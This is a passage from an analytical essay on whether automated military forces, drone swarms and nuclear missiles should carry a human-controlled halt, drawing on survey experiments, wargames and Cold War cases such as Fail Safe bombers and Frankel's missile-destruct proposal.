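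Automated escalation already happens in commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did more damage, as automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% in an afternoon. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, some human investors made it worse by joining in the selling, so having people involved is not the same as having somebody who can stop the process.

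Suppose two swarms exchange fire once a second, each answering with a blow 10% heavier than the last. The blows are three times as heavy after 12 seconds, 17 times as heavy after 30 seconds and about 300 times as heavy after a minute. If the quickest of the ten officials needs a minute to understand what is happening, the other nine can't bring about a halt any sooner. A halt in such an exchange therefore has to be at least partly automatic.

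Stock exchanges use automatic "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too fast. In the flash crash, prices began to steady after the main futures market paused for only five seconds. But an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, and as Altmann and Sauer point out, no such authority exists over states.

One side could still fit a breaker alone, but whether that helps depends on the other side's software. If A's drones stop firing after 12 seconds and B's software only returns fire, B's drones have no fire to return and the exchange ends. If B's software is designed to win, B's drones will use the pause to destroy A's. A state could reduce this danger with a breaker that stops attacks but leaves its interceptors working. It could also keep automatic fire out of its offensive weapons. Altmann and Sauer note that the spiral needs automated weapons on both sides.

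The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would put breakers in every country's systems, set to trip when a measure of escalation rose too quickly. The measure would be based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. Sensors would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening. The center acknowledges that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the limit, and accepts that defenders would suffer some short-term defeats in order to avoid a wider war. That trade-off may suit a large power that loses a skirmish, but it is a bad one for a small state that loses its only port. Altmann and Sauer also warn that autonomy depends on software, which a state could change within minutes of an inspection.

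### What governments have promised

Governments have gone further with nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control over decisions to use them, and the commitment in that year's American nuclear posture review also covered decisions to end their use. China publicly accepted the principle of human control in its November 2024 agreement with the United States. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. In June 2026 they described progress among nuclear-armed states since 2024 as modest and said much work remained.

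These promises reduce the fear that a machine will start a nuclear war, but they offer much less assurance that anyone could stop one. Even if a president personally orders a ballistic missile launch, as the promises require, nobody can recall the missile. The promises also do not cover conventional drones, where the pressure to automate is stronger. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except where events move faster than human reactions. But according to Altmann and Sauer, he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider.

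### Ending a war

A government needs a halt most when it wants to accept a ceasefire. In 1940 a German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city and ordered a raid to be ready so that the threat would be more credible. The city surrendered, but because the raid was already prepared, his order to call it off reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives on the city he had promised to spare.

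Iran had a related problem in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. On 1 March, after an attack killed the supreme leader, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that a strike on Oman "was not our choice." Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) and NDTV quoted him as saying that units had become "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions issued in advance. Oman had been an intermediary in the nuclear talks, so the strike hit a country whose help Iran might have needed to end the war.

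Araghchi nevertheless presented this decentralisation as a strength, claiming that it lets Iran decide "when — and how — the war will end" (Business Today, 2026). It probably did help Iran to keep fighting after its leader's death, but ending the fighting was harder. When a ceasefire came in April, the new supreme leader ordered all units to stop firing (India TV, 2026). Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar still reported missile and drone attacks in the hours after the ceasefire began, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts ‘overwhelming victory’ in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire*.

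TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that Iran had warned that word of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said that Iran should find a "carrier pigeon" for its remote troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’* (2026), but he had an interest in making Iran's command look broken. It was unclear whether the attacks came from poor communications or from units that rejected the deal, according to the Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026).

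People commanded these units, so the comparison with automated forces is loose. A human commander may keep fighting because he disagrees with a ceasefire, and a drone lacks that reason. But if a drone strikes after the ceasefire begins, the country it hits still cannot tell whether the stop order failed or nobody sent one. If that country assumes nobody sent one, it may start fighting again.

Pauly suggests putting expiry dates on sanctions. A state could do the same with drone attacks, for example by building the drones to return after three days unless they receive a new order. The enemy could then expect the attacks to end even if every radio link had failed, and killing the state's leaders would not prevent the first three days of retaliation. The drawback is that the enemy would know how long it had to hold out.

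### Whether restraint looks like weakness

Being able to stop has different effects from wanting to stop, although a state that advertises the ability may look as if it wants to use it, and Pauly accepts that reassuring signals can look like a lack of resolve. A small extension of the port example can show how the effects differ.

Let *a* be the chance that a stop order works. Let *w*<sub>c</sub> be the chance that somebody gives the order if the neighbour complies, and *w*<sub>d</sub> the chance that somebody gives it if the neighbour defies. Myerson's gap, between the chance of punishment after defiance and the chance after compliance, is then

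*a* × (*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>d</sub>).

The neighbour has no reason to comply if nobody can stop the drones, because *a* is then zero, however determined the officials are. The same is true if the officials would stop the drones whatever the neighbour does, because the bracket is then zero, however good the halt is. The state therefore wants a reliable halt controlled by people who will use it only if the neighbour complies.

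Suppose stop orders work 90% of the time, and somebody is certain to give one once the neighbour withdraws. With a single official who has a 10% chance of ordering a stop despite the neighbour's defiance, defiance raises the chance of further punishment by 81 percentage points. With ten such officials acting independently, the increase is 31 points. The neighbour needed a difference of more than 25 points to leave the port at the start, so it still leaves. With thirteen officials, the difference is 23 points, and the neighbour stays. The neighbour would be more willing to leave if the radio link were better or the officials were harder to frighten.

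The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a government can promise restraint without looking weak. The United States threatened to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles stayed and promised not to invade if they left. It also secretly offered to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Russian archives indicate that Khrushchev was preparing to accept the promise even without the Turkish trade. Pauly concludes that the promise mattered more than the trade, though he acknowledges that few historians agree. Kennedy could clearly still invade, and both leaders faced the danger of nuclear war, so the promise was not Khrushchev's only reason to withdraw the missiles.

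Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* uses the same reasoning to advise that reassurance should accompany deterrence and need not replace it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* adds that promises of restraint depend partly on a reputation for restraint. An official who stops the drones when the neighbour withdraws makes the next promise easier to believe. If he stops them while the neighbour is still advancing, the neighbour learns that it can keep the port.

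## Are automated threats believed more? Evidence from experiments

Commitment theory predicts that an enemy will fear a threat more when a machine will carry it out, because a person might decide not to. Schelling supported this with stories and small models. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested it on the British public and on members of parliament (MPs), who read about a Russian nuclear threat and said how Britain should respond. In one version Vladimir Putin controlled the weapons, and in the other a computer did. The two studies of the public assigned the versions at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the wording.

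### A nuclear threat over Estonia

The story is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Putin still leads Russia, and his army has invaded Estonia, which Britain has promised to defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

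In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch a weapon. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch one by itself if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangements, so participants didn't have to guess whether the automated system existed.

Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and rated their support for crossing it on a seven-point scale. They also estimated the chance that Russia would fire by mistake even if NATO held back. In the earlier notation, the estimate for crossing the line is *p*, and the estimate for a mistake is close to Myerson's *q*, the chance of punishment without provocation.

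Schwartz and Horowitz explained in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that all participants began with a milder story in which Putin warned NATO not to attack his troops but did not mention nuclear weapons. The answers to that story help show how large the effect of automation is.

### What changed when a computer took over

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 respondents, chosen to match the British census on age, sex and ethnicity. About half read each version. Automation raised respondents' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made them more reluctant to cross the line, with 20% strongly opposed when a computer was in control, compared with 10.9% when Putin was.

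Overall opinion changed less. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% after the vague warning to 45% after an explicit nuclear threat. Between the two explicit versions it varied only from 42% to 47%, so putting a computer in charge changed support about half as much as mentioning nuclear weapons did. The simple condition for deterrence implies this result, because a rise of 12 points in *p* changes the decision only of people who were already close to the highest risk they would accept. Someone who would accept a 90% risk for Estonia's sake, or refuse a 5% one, would not change their decision.

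Automation also raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points, yet participants were more willing to back down. This does not fit well with Myerson's account, in which a threat works through the gap between *p* and *q*. If *p* rises by 12 points and *q* by 13, the gap does not widen, so people who reasoned this way would be no more willing to back down than before.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may persuade a target to give way. That makes sense if giving way ends the crisis and Russia then switches the computer off. The computer would then work more like Schelling's roulette wheel, where the risk adds up until the enemy complies, than like a promise to punish one particular act. Respondents may instead have found the computer frightening without reasoning this way.

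In the earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz estimated that greater belief in the threat explained just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. This estimate is less reliable than the main results because researchers cannot assign beliefs at random, but it suggests that other motives could explain much of the effect.

They had also expected an automated threat to hurt Russia politically by making the British public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference on any of these between the automated and the human-controlled threat, perhaps because either kind of nuclear threat had already alarmed people about as much as it could. But explicit nuclear threats had all three effects when compared with the vague warning. A government that went straight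 from hints to an automated threat would therefore still provoke these reactions, although it would gain leverage at once and the extra military spending would hurt it only years later.

### Members of parliament

A second study of the public, in February 2024, used slightly different wording. The third, in October 2024, used that wording to survey 117 MPs through the polling company YouGov. Because there were so few MPs, each read both explicit versions, in random order.

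| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Did the text say who makes the final decision? | Yes | No | No |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |
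| Did it make an accident seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs thought the computer was barely more likely than Putin to fire, but they were less willing to defy it. Their weak response on credibility is unusual, since Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 experimental effects in which politicians and other elites nearly always reacted in the same direction as the public, and usually about as strongly.

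The fall in support for crossing the line is real but small. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 respondents, and the average answer moved by only 0.18 on the full seven-point scale. An MP who reads both versions can also guess what the researchers are comparing, but this is probably a minor problem, since earlier research found that people rarely change their answers to please researchers. Reading both versions could also have hidden an effect, because an MP who wanted to look consistent would have given the same answer twice.

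Schwartz and Horowitz offer two guesses about why the MPs would back down from an automated threat that seemed no more likely to be real. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it in a crisis. They may also have thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving way to something unprecedented.

In the simple condition for deterrence, only the average risk matters, so the first guess requires changing that condition. An MP who is certain that the risk is 39% and one who thinks it equally likely to be 9% or 69% face the same expected loss, so they should make the same choice. The second MP would be more cautious only if he disliked the uncertainty itself. Many people do. If foreign leaders are among them, a law that lets any of ten officials stop a strike might frighten them more than its effect on the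 average suggests, because ten strangers are hard to predict. But the MPs in the study were not asked how sure they were, so this is speculation.

The second guess is that an automated threat may make giving way less politically damaging, because the enemy's leaders can tell their voters that they faced an unstoppable machine. This effect doesn't depend on uncertainty, and it could occur without the threat becoming any more believable. If this is right, a state that is well known to be able to halt its automated forces would lose some of its leverage, because the enemy's leaders could no longer use that excuse.

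### One missing sentence

A change in wording between the first two studies comes closest to testing the effect of a halt. In the first study, respondents given the automated version read that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second study because a real system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the human-controlled version. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

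This is roughly what we would expect if easy stopping weakens deterrence. The machine was less effective at making people give way once the text no longer ruled out an override.

That reading is uncertain for two reasons. First, no participant in the second study read that anyone could stop the launch. The automated version still described the response as completely automated, so many readers may have pictured the same unstoppable computer as before. Second, the human-controlled version no longer included the sentence about Putin's final decision, so his order to launch at the first sign of an attack may have sounded more automatic. This could have narrowed the difference between the two versions without making the computer any less frightening.

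The two studies also took place five months apart, with different people. Participants were randomly assigned to read about the computer or not within each study, but they were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so any change in British opinion about Russia over the winter could have affected the comparison.

Automation could also have the same effect in both studies even if only one result is statistically significant. Suppose, with invented figures, that automation raised opposition to crossing the line by 6 points in the first study and by 4 points in the second, and that each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points. Only the first effect would pass the usual significance test. But the difference would be only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

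A proper test would keep the story fixed and vary only who can stop the launch. One group might read that nobody can, another that Putin can, a third that any one of ten officials can, and a fourth that six of the ten must agree to stop it. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 4-point difference between two versions with 80% probability would take about 880 people per version, or about 3,500 for all four.

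The first study gives a rough idea of how much one person's control can weaken a threat. A president who makes the final decision can always decline to fire, so he has at least as much power to prevent the strike as any halt holder. Taking that power away from Putin added 12.3 points. A halt holder who had to act in time to stop a launch already under way would presumably weaken the threat by less than that.

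It is much harder to estimate how much ten people would reduce the threat's credibility. Suppose, for illustration, that the public puts the chance of a strike at 62% with the computer in control and 50% with Putin in control. This implies that one person with a choice would let through about 81% of the strikes the computer would make. The chance of a strike would fall to 7% if ten people each did the same independently, but would stay at 50% if all ten thought exactly alike. The British results are compatible with either figure.

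### A threat that protects a conquest

In all three studies, Russia makes the threat to keep a country it has just invaded, whereas the ten officials belong to a state that would retaliate if attacked. Schwartz and Horowitz chose an aggressive threat because sceptics doubt that such nuclear threats can work. They note that the threat could count as deterrence, since Russia wants to prevent NATO from acting, or as compellence, since it wants NATO to abandon an existing promise.

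Automation probably adds less credibility to a threat to retaliate than to a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia. Putin has strong reasons not to start such a war, so people doubt that he would, and a computer that would launch regardless removes some of that doubt. If a nuclear strike had destroyed Moscow, few people would doubt that a surviving Russian leader would fire back. When observers already put the chance of retaliation at 90%, automation can add at most 10 percentage points. It could add more if the attack were small or ambiguous, because a human leader might then choose not to retaliate.

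The respondents were also in a different position from an attacker. They were deciding whether to rescue an ally from an invasion they had not wanted. A government planning an invasion has chosen the time and place, expects to gain from it, and may have decided long ago that the defender is bluffing. British voters' hesitation is therefore weak evidence that such a government would hesitate.

Other features of the story make Russia's threat either harder or easier to believe. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty duty to help Estonia, and Russia has made nuclear threats before without carrying them out, so its threats are harder to believe. But Russia once had a semi-automatic launch system, and it has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which makes it more believable that it would take a terrible risk. Schwartz and Horowitz think these features roughly balance.

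The experiments leave open whether the findings carry over to conventional weapons. The effect would probably be weaker, because conventional retaliation does less harm. A rise of 12 percentage points in *p* adds 12 to the expected loss of an attacker who stands to lose 100, but only 2.4 for one who stands to lose 20. Even for nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the changes they found "meaningful but modest" and point out that many respondents did not change their views.

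### When the enemy destroys only machines

Two incidents in 2015 fit Leys's suggestion that a state will feel less pressure to hit back when it loses only machines. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The two incidents may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, designed a wargame in which only the aircraft varied. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing American planners at a regional air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other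 three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. Two of the teams that lost a crew also decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could widen the conflict.

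There were only seven games, but all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft chose a strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three teams would have chosen a strike whatever they lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar incident. They too preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so grief for the dead cannot be the whole explanation.

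This suggests that the ten officials would be readier to stop the retaliation if an attack destroyed only machines. In the earlier calculation for an attacker who gains 50, raising each official's chance of stopping a real retaliation from 10% to 30% cut the number of officials who could hold the power to halt it, with the threat still deterring, from six to one. An enemy that understood this would attack drones first and avoid the barracks. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames, players were more inclined to shoot down a rival's drones when they did not expect retaliation.

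The same restraint makes a small incident less likely to grow into a war, which is part of what supporters of a visible halt want. Several players on the teams that lost a drone still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring harsher responses, particularly from a state with few drones to spare.

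These games differ from a decision to halt an automated force. People flew the drones remotely, and the players decided whether to order a strike, whereas a halt holder decides whether to interrupt one that will otherwise go ahead. The drone teams held back from striking because they were reluctant to take a drastic step, and the same reluctance might keep an official from halting a strike, particularly if he has only minutes to decide. The players were also military people advising a commander, while ministers and judges may pay more attention to public anger. The finding also applies only when an attack destroys equipment and kills no one. If the neighbour shells a port, people die, and the officials would feel more like the teams that had lost a crew.

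### Autonomy as a signal of resolve

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that RAND researchers ran about AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. Players could put their forces on different autonomous settings, which they used to signal resolve and commitment.

Raising the level of autonomy signals to the enemy that fewer people will have a chance to say no, so these players acted as if commitment theory were right. Their choices show what they hoped the enemy would think, whereas the British experiments measured what the people being threatened believed. The signal also has the same weakness as Schelling's black box with an off switch, because someone who can turn the autonomy up can usually turn it down again.

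RAND also concluded from the game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This is compatible with the British finding that a computer made a threat more believable, because the British experiments varied who decides to fire. The comparison of crewed and uncrewed systems is about who is in danger when the enemy attacks, as the soldiers in West Berlin were. The game also suggested that an ally would not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment to its security.

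The players' signals were dangerous because the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between the two sides in a crisis, especially signals meant to calm things down. A player who increased autonomy to look determined might therefore have a force that kept fighting after the enemy had begun to back away, which is the failure of assurance that Pauly describes.

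RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends wargames on further scenarios. A single game can show that fast machines might draw two sides into a wider fight, but not how often this would happen or whether a person with a stop button would have prevented it.

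## How states have treated stops on deterrent forces

During the Cold War, United States headquarters could order a nuclear bomber crew home at any time before it dropped its bombs. Nobody could recall a nuclear missile in flight, partly because officials feared that an enemy would learn how to trigger a recall.

### Bombers that turned back by default

In 1958 the American nuclear threat still rested mainly on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), because the country's big ballistic missiles were not yet operational. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, published that year, describes a procedure called Fail Safe, which was meant to keep a false alarm from starting a war. If radar showed something that nobody could identify, SAC's commander or a deputy immediately sent the alert crews towards their targets. Crews had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded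 order to continue, which they had to check with their base and then have confirmed again. Normally only the president could give the final order to attack, and even after that, headquarters could recall the bombers until they released their bombs.

Fail Safe included two ways to stop the bombers. They turned back if they reached the turning point without confirmed orders to go on. Once they had those orders and had flown past that point, they continued to their targets unless a message recalled them. Soviet jamming would therefore have cancelled the retaliation if it began early, but made it impossible to cancel if it began late. The invented state's drones resemble bombers that have already passed the turning point.

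The American government was open about its ability to recall bombers. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Fail Safe procedure foolproof. A few years later, novels and films such as *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* suggested that the Air Force might start a war by accident. According to Burr (2010), an editor at the National Security Archive, the Air Force responded with a documentary about how tightly the president controlled its weapons. The Air Force was defending itself on both occasions, so Twining's claim and the documentary are better evidence of what it wanted people to believe than of how the bombers would have operated in a war.

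Being able to recall the bombers also made them useful as signals. Time reports that the United States put alert crews into the air during the 1956 Suez crisis so that they would show up on Soviet radar. A government can do this in a fairly minor crisis because it can call the aircraft back. But that also makes the flights weaker evidence of its resolve, much as an off switch weakened Schelling's black box.

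The Soviet Union complained about the flights to the UN Security Council in April 1958, and the Council voted on the matter at its *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958). The Soviet delegate, Sobolev, said that only the American government could prevent "a spontaneous outbreak of atomic war", by halting the flights. His draft resolution, which asked the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards other countries' frontiers, lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal for an inspection zone in the Arctic. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, said the Soviet complaint was an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks" for a surprise attack.

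Sobolev's complaint suggests that the Americans' power to recall the bombers had not made Moscow less afraid of them. But he was speaking in public, in a quarrel where each side accused the other of propaganda. The Soviet government would have gained by making the Americans look reckless even if it privately felt safe.

President Eisenhower privately had a similar worry. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on an American overflight dispute in 1958, his military advisers had told him that he would have to retaliate if Soviet aircraft seemed to be heading for the United States. He thought that Soviet leaders might think the same way and might mistake an American overflight for the start of a nuclear war. The note is good evidence of what Eisenhower feared, but he was guessing about how Soviet leaders would react.

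Ten years later, the Soviet complaint was about accidents. After an American B-52 bomber crashed in Greenland, the Soviet Politburo (1968) approved a statement for its ambassador in Washington that called flights with nuclear weapons on board "senseless and dangerous" to many thousands of people. Being able to recall bombers does not prevent them from crashing. The statement was also a diplomatic protest, so it is not conclusive evidence of what Soviet leaders thought of the bombers as a deterrent.

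### Why missiles have no recall

A missile has no crew to turn it around, so a stop after launch would have to be a device on the missile. Missiles on test flights usually carry one, an explosive charge that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, repeat an account from Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* that Strategic Air Command refused to fit the charges to operational missiles in case the Soviet Union found a way to set them all off in flight.

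SAC accepted a similar risk with its bombers, since an enemy might have forged a recall order. The difference may be that a bomber crew can question a suspicious order, whereas a missile can only check whether a code matches the one in its memory. An enemy with the right codes could also destroy a whole force of missiles within minutes.

The Air Force focused instead on stops before launch. In 1961 a committee chaired by the engineer James Fletcher examined the new Minuteman missile, which it classed among "highly automated" nuclear weapons. The Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) found the Defense Department's existing safety directive inadequate for such weapons. The committee recommended a system that would keep every missile disabled until it received an enabling order, sent separately from the command network that carried launch orders. An error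 or intruder on one channel alone could not launch a missile.

The committee also asked for research on how much safety the Air Force would gain by involving more people in critical steps, possibly at different places. It wanted a simple barrier to keep the two launch officers from seeing each other during a launch. It did not explain the barrier in its summary, but one likely purpose was to stop one officer from pressuring the other, so that their judgements stayed independent.

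The committee compared its options by safety, flexibility, cost and delay. The summary does not discuss whether an extra lock would make the Soviet Union doubt that the missiles would fire.

Stops before launch can still fail. In January 1984 a faulty guidance computer made operators think that a Minuteman missile carrying three warheads was preparing to launch itself. *Launch Under Attack*, published by War on the Rocks, recounts that security forces hurried to park a truck on top of the silo. The officer in charge later denied that there had been a real danger, but parking a truck was the established procedure, so whoever established it had thought such a launch possible.

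Matthew Costlow, in a 2024 letter published by the Arms Control Association, points out that the Air Force still requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable. This is a fair reply to the worry that a missile could launch by itself, but the safeguards do not help if the president orders a launch because of a false warning. Von Hippel (2024) says in *The Author Responds* that this second danger is the one he was writing about.

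### Frankel's plan to destroy missiles in flight

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that nuclear missiles should also have a stop after launch. He pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any of its nuclear weapons involved in an accident. Frankel observed that the United States had never given itself the means to do this with a missile in flight, and he could not find any official study of the idea.

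In Frankel's plan, satellites or radar would detect a launch and alert a control centre. If the launch was unauthorised, the centre would send a coded signal by satellite to destroy the missile, and would tell the target country what was happening. Most of the time available for this comes after the engines burn out. By Allen and Levin's figures, a land-based missile climbs under power for about 5 minutes and then coasts for another 20 to 25. Frankel thought the powered climb would usually be too short to detect a launch, establish whether it was authorised and send the order.

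Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but Frankel thought this was not enough because the country under the missile's path would still see it coming and might fire back. A conventional explosion would be visible on radar, but a dishonest government could stage one that left the warhead intact. He therefore suggested setting off the warhead itself in space, at very low power, because the target country's satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean and broadcast its new course. To prevent retaliation, the other side thus has to be convinced that the halt worked.

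Frankel argued that the people who may order a launch should also hold the power to destroy the missiles, because only they can say which launches are unauthorised. If the president's authority to launch passed to a lower commander, the authority to destroy would have to pass with it. His proposal limits the power to stop to a few people, which is almost the reverse of the ten-official law. It protects against a rogue officer or a fault in the machinery, but not against a president who orders a war that nobody else wants.

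The main objection to Frankel's plan was that an enemy might learn the codes. Frankel answered that each code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. If a missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing correctly.

Theft is a more serious problem than guessing, and it could damage deterrence more than its probability suggests. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the enemy has stolen all the codes, and a 90% chance of retaliation if it hasn't. An outsider would put the overall chance of retaliation at about 88%, which is enough to deter almost anyone. But the enemy knows whether it has the codes. If it does, it can attack without fear of those missiles, and their owner may not notice that the threat no longer works.

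Frankel proposed storing different missiles' codes in separate places, so that a thief who got into one of them could stop only part of the force. He also suggested splitting each code among several centres, so that a minimum number of them would have to combine their pieces to destroy a missile. This raises the stop threshold, which makes the codes harder to steal but also makes it slower to stop the force.

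Frankel admitted that no design could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy had told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel proposed a second signal, the "disable code", which would switch off a missile's ability to receive the destruct order. Nobody could switch it back on remotely. The missiles could be stopped in peacetime and in a crisis, but once the president had irrevocably decided on war, he could send the disable code to make stolen destruct codes useless.

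This lets a president keep the ability to destroy the missiles until he has decided to fight and then give it up, as in Schelling's example of burning a bridge. It is useful against spies, but it does less for credibility if the enemy thinks the president is easily frightened, because the president decides whether to send the disable code. Losing the code is also dangerous, because a rogue commander who obtained it could launch missiles that the president was then unable to destroy. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes with senior leaders even when lower commanders had the power to launch.

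### Could a halt make a threat more believable?

Frankel also argued that being able to destroy missiles in flight might make a threat to launch on warning more credible. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them in their silos. An enemy might doubt that a president would do this with only a few minutes to judge the warning. A president who could destroy the missiles after launch would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real, and so might be more willing to fire.

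For example, suppose a president would have to be at least 95% sure of an attack before launching missiles he could not stop, and the first warning makes him 80% sure. He waits, and an enemy who expects him to wait can hope to destroy the missiles on the ground. If the president could destroy his missiles in flight, he might launch at 80%, which would make his threat to launch more believable.

Leaders might launch missiles with a destruct signal too readily, as they might with recallable drones. In this example the warning has a 20% chance of being false, so even if the destruct signal works 95% of the time, a president who launches has a 1% chance of hitting a country that did not attack. Frankel acknowledged that a president might be tempted to "play chicken" with missiles he could call off, but thought this unlikely given the previous 40 years.

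This argument applies only when a person has to decide to launch. The invented state's drones launch on their own, so making them easy to halt makes a launch more likely only if it persuades the legislature to switch them on.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they firmly opposed locks that would stop them from firing without a code. They were also very uncomfortable with destruct devices, which might make the missiles less reliable. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct devices. Frankel reasoned that a commander has finished his job once the missile has left, so destroying it does not interfere with his command.

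The United States did not adopt the plan, though people have revived the idea. Cole (2001), in a short note in *Strategic Weapons*, mentions a proposal by former senator Sam Nunn that Russia, the United States and other countries put self-destruct devices on their missiles, as a cheaper protection than missile defence. Allen and Levin want Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman, to include the ability to disarm a missile in flight. They argue that modern encryption has made the old fear of sabotage outdated. One of their options is to disarm the warhead quietly, which would conflict with Frankel's point that the target needs proof.

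Frankel expected each superpower to want the other to have such a system. The 1971 agreement fits that expectation, since both governments wanted missiles launched by accident to be destroyed. It does not show whether either government would have feared a deliberate attack less if the other could call it off.

### Many vetoes and Healey's two percentages

In the early 1960s the United States promoted a Multilateral Force for NATO, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles and crewed by several allied countries. Critics complained that nobody would believe in a force that needed so many governments' consent before it could fire. NATO never built the fleet.

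The vetoes in this plan would have operated before launch. A government that was undecided or could not be reached would have blocked the missiles, just as one that refused would have. An undecided official under the ten-official law would not have that effect.

Allies might care about vetoes more than an enemy would, and a remark by Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, helps to explain why. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes him as saying that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter a Soviet attack but 95% to reassure the allies. Healey meant these numbers rhetorically and had not measured them.

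A 5% chance of retaliation could plausibly deter an attacker that would lose more than 20 times what it hoped to gain, which is easy to imagine in a nuclear war. But an ally wants the attack never to happen, and a 5% chance that its protector will act is a poor basis for the decisions it may face about whether to build its own weapons or make terms with the enemy.

If Healey was roughly right, vetoes harm reassurance much more than deterrence. Suppose each government would consent to a justified retaliation 90% of the time, independently of the others. Up to 28 governments could then hold a veto before the chance of retaliation fell below the 5% needed for deterrence, but a single veto would take it below the 95% needed to reassure allies. Even if each government consented 99% of the time, at most five could hold a veto without taking the chance below 95%.

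An ally could want a veto for itself but not for the others. A West German government, for example, might have valued its own veto because it could prevent a nuclear war on German soil. Giving every ally a veto would then have eased its fear of such a war but increased its fear that another ally would block a nuclear response in its defense.

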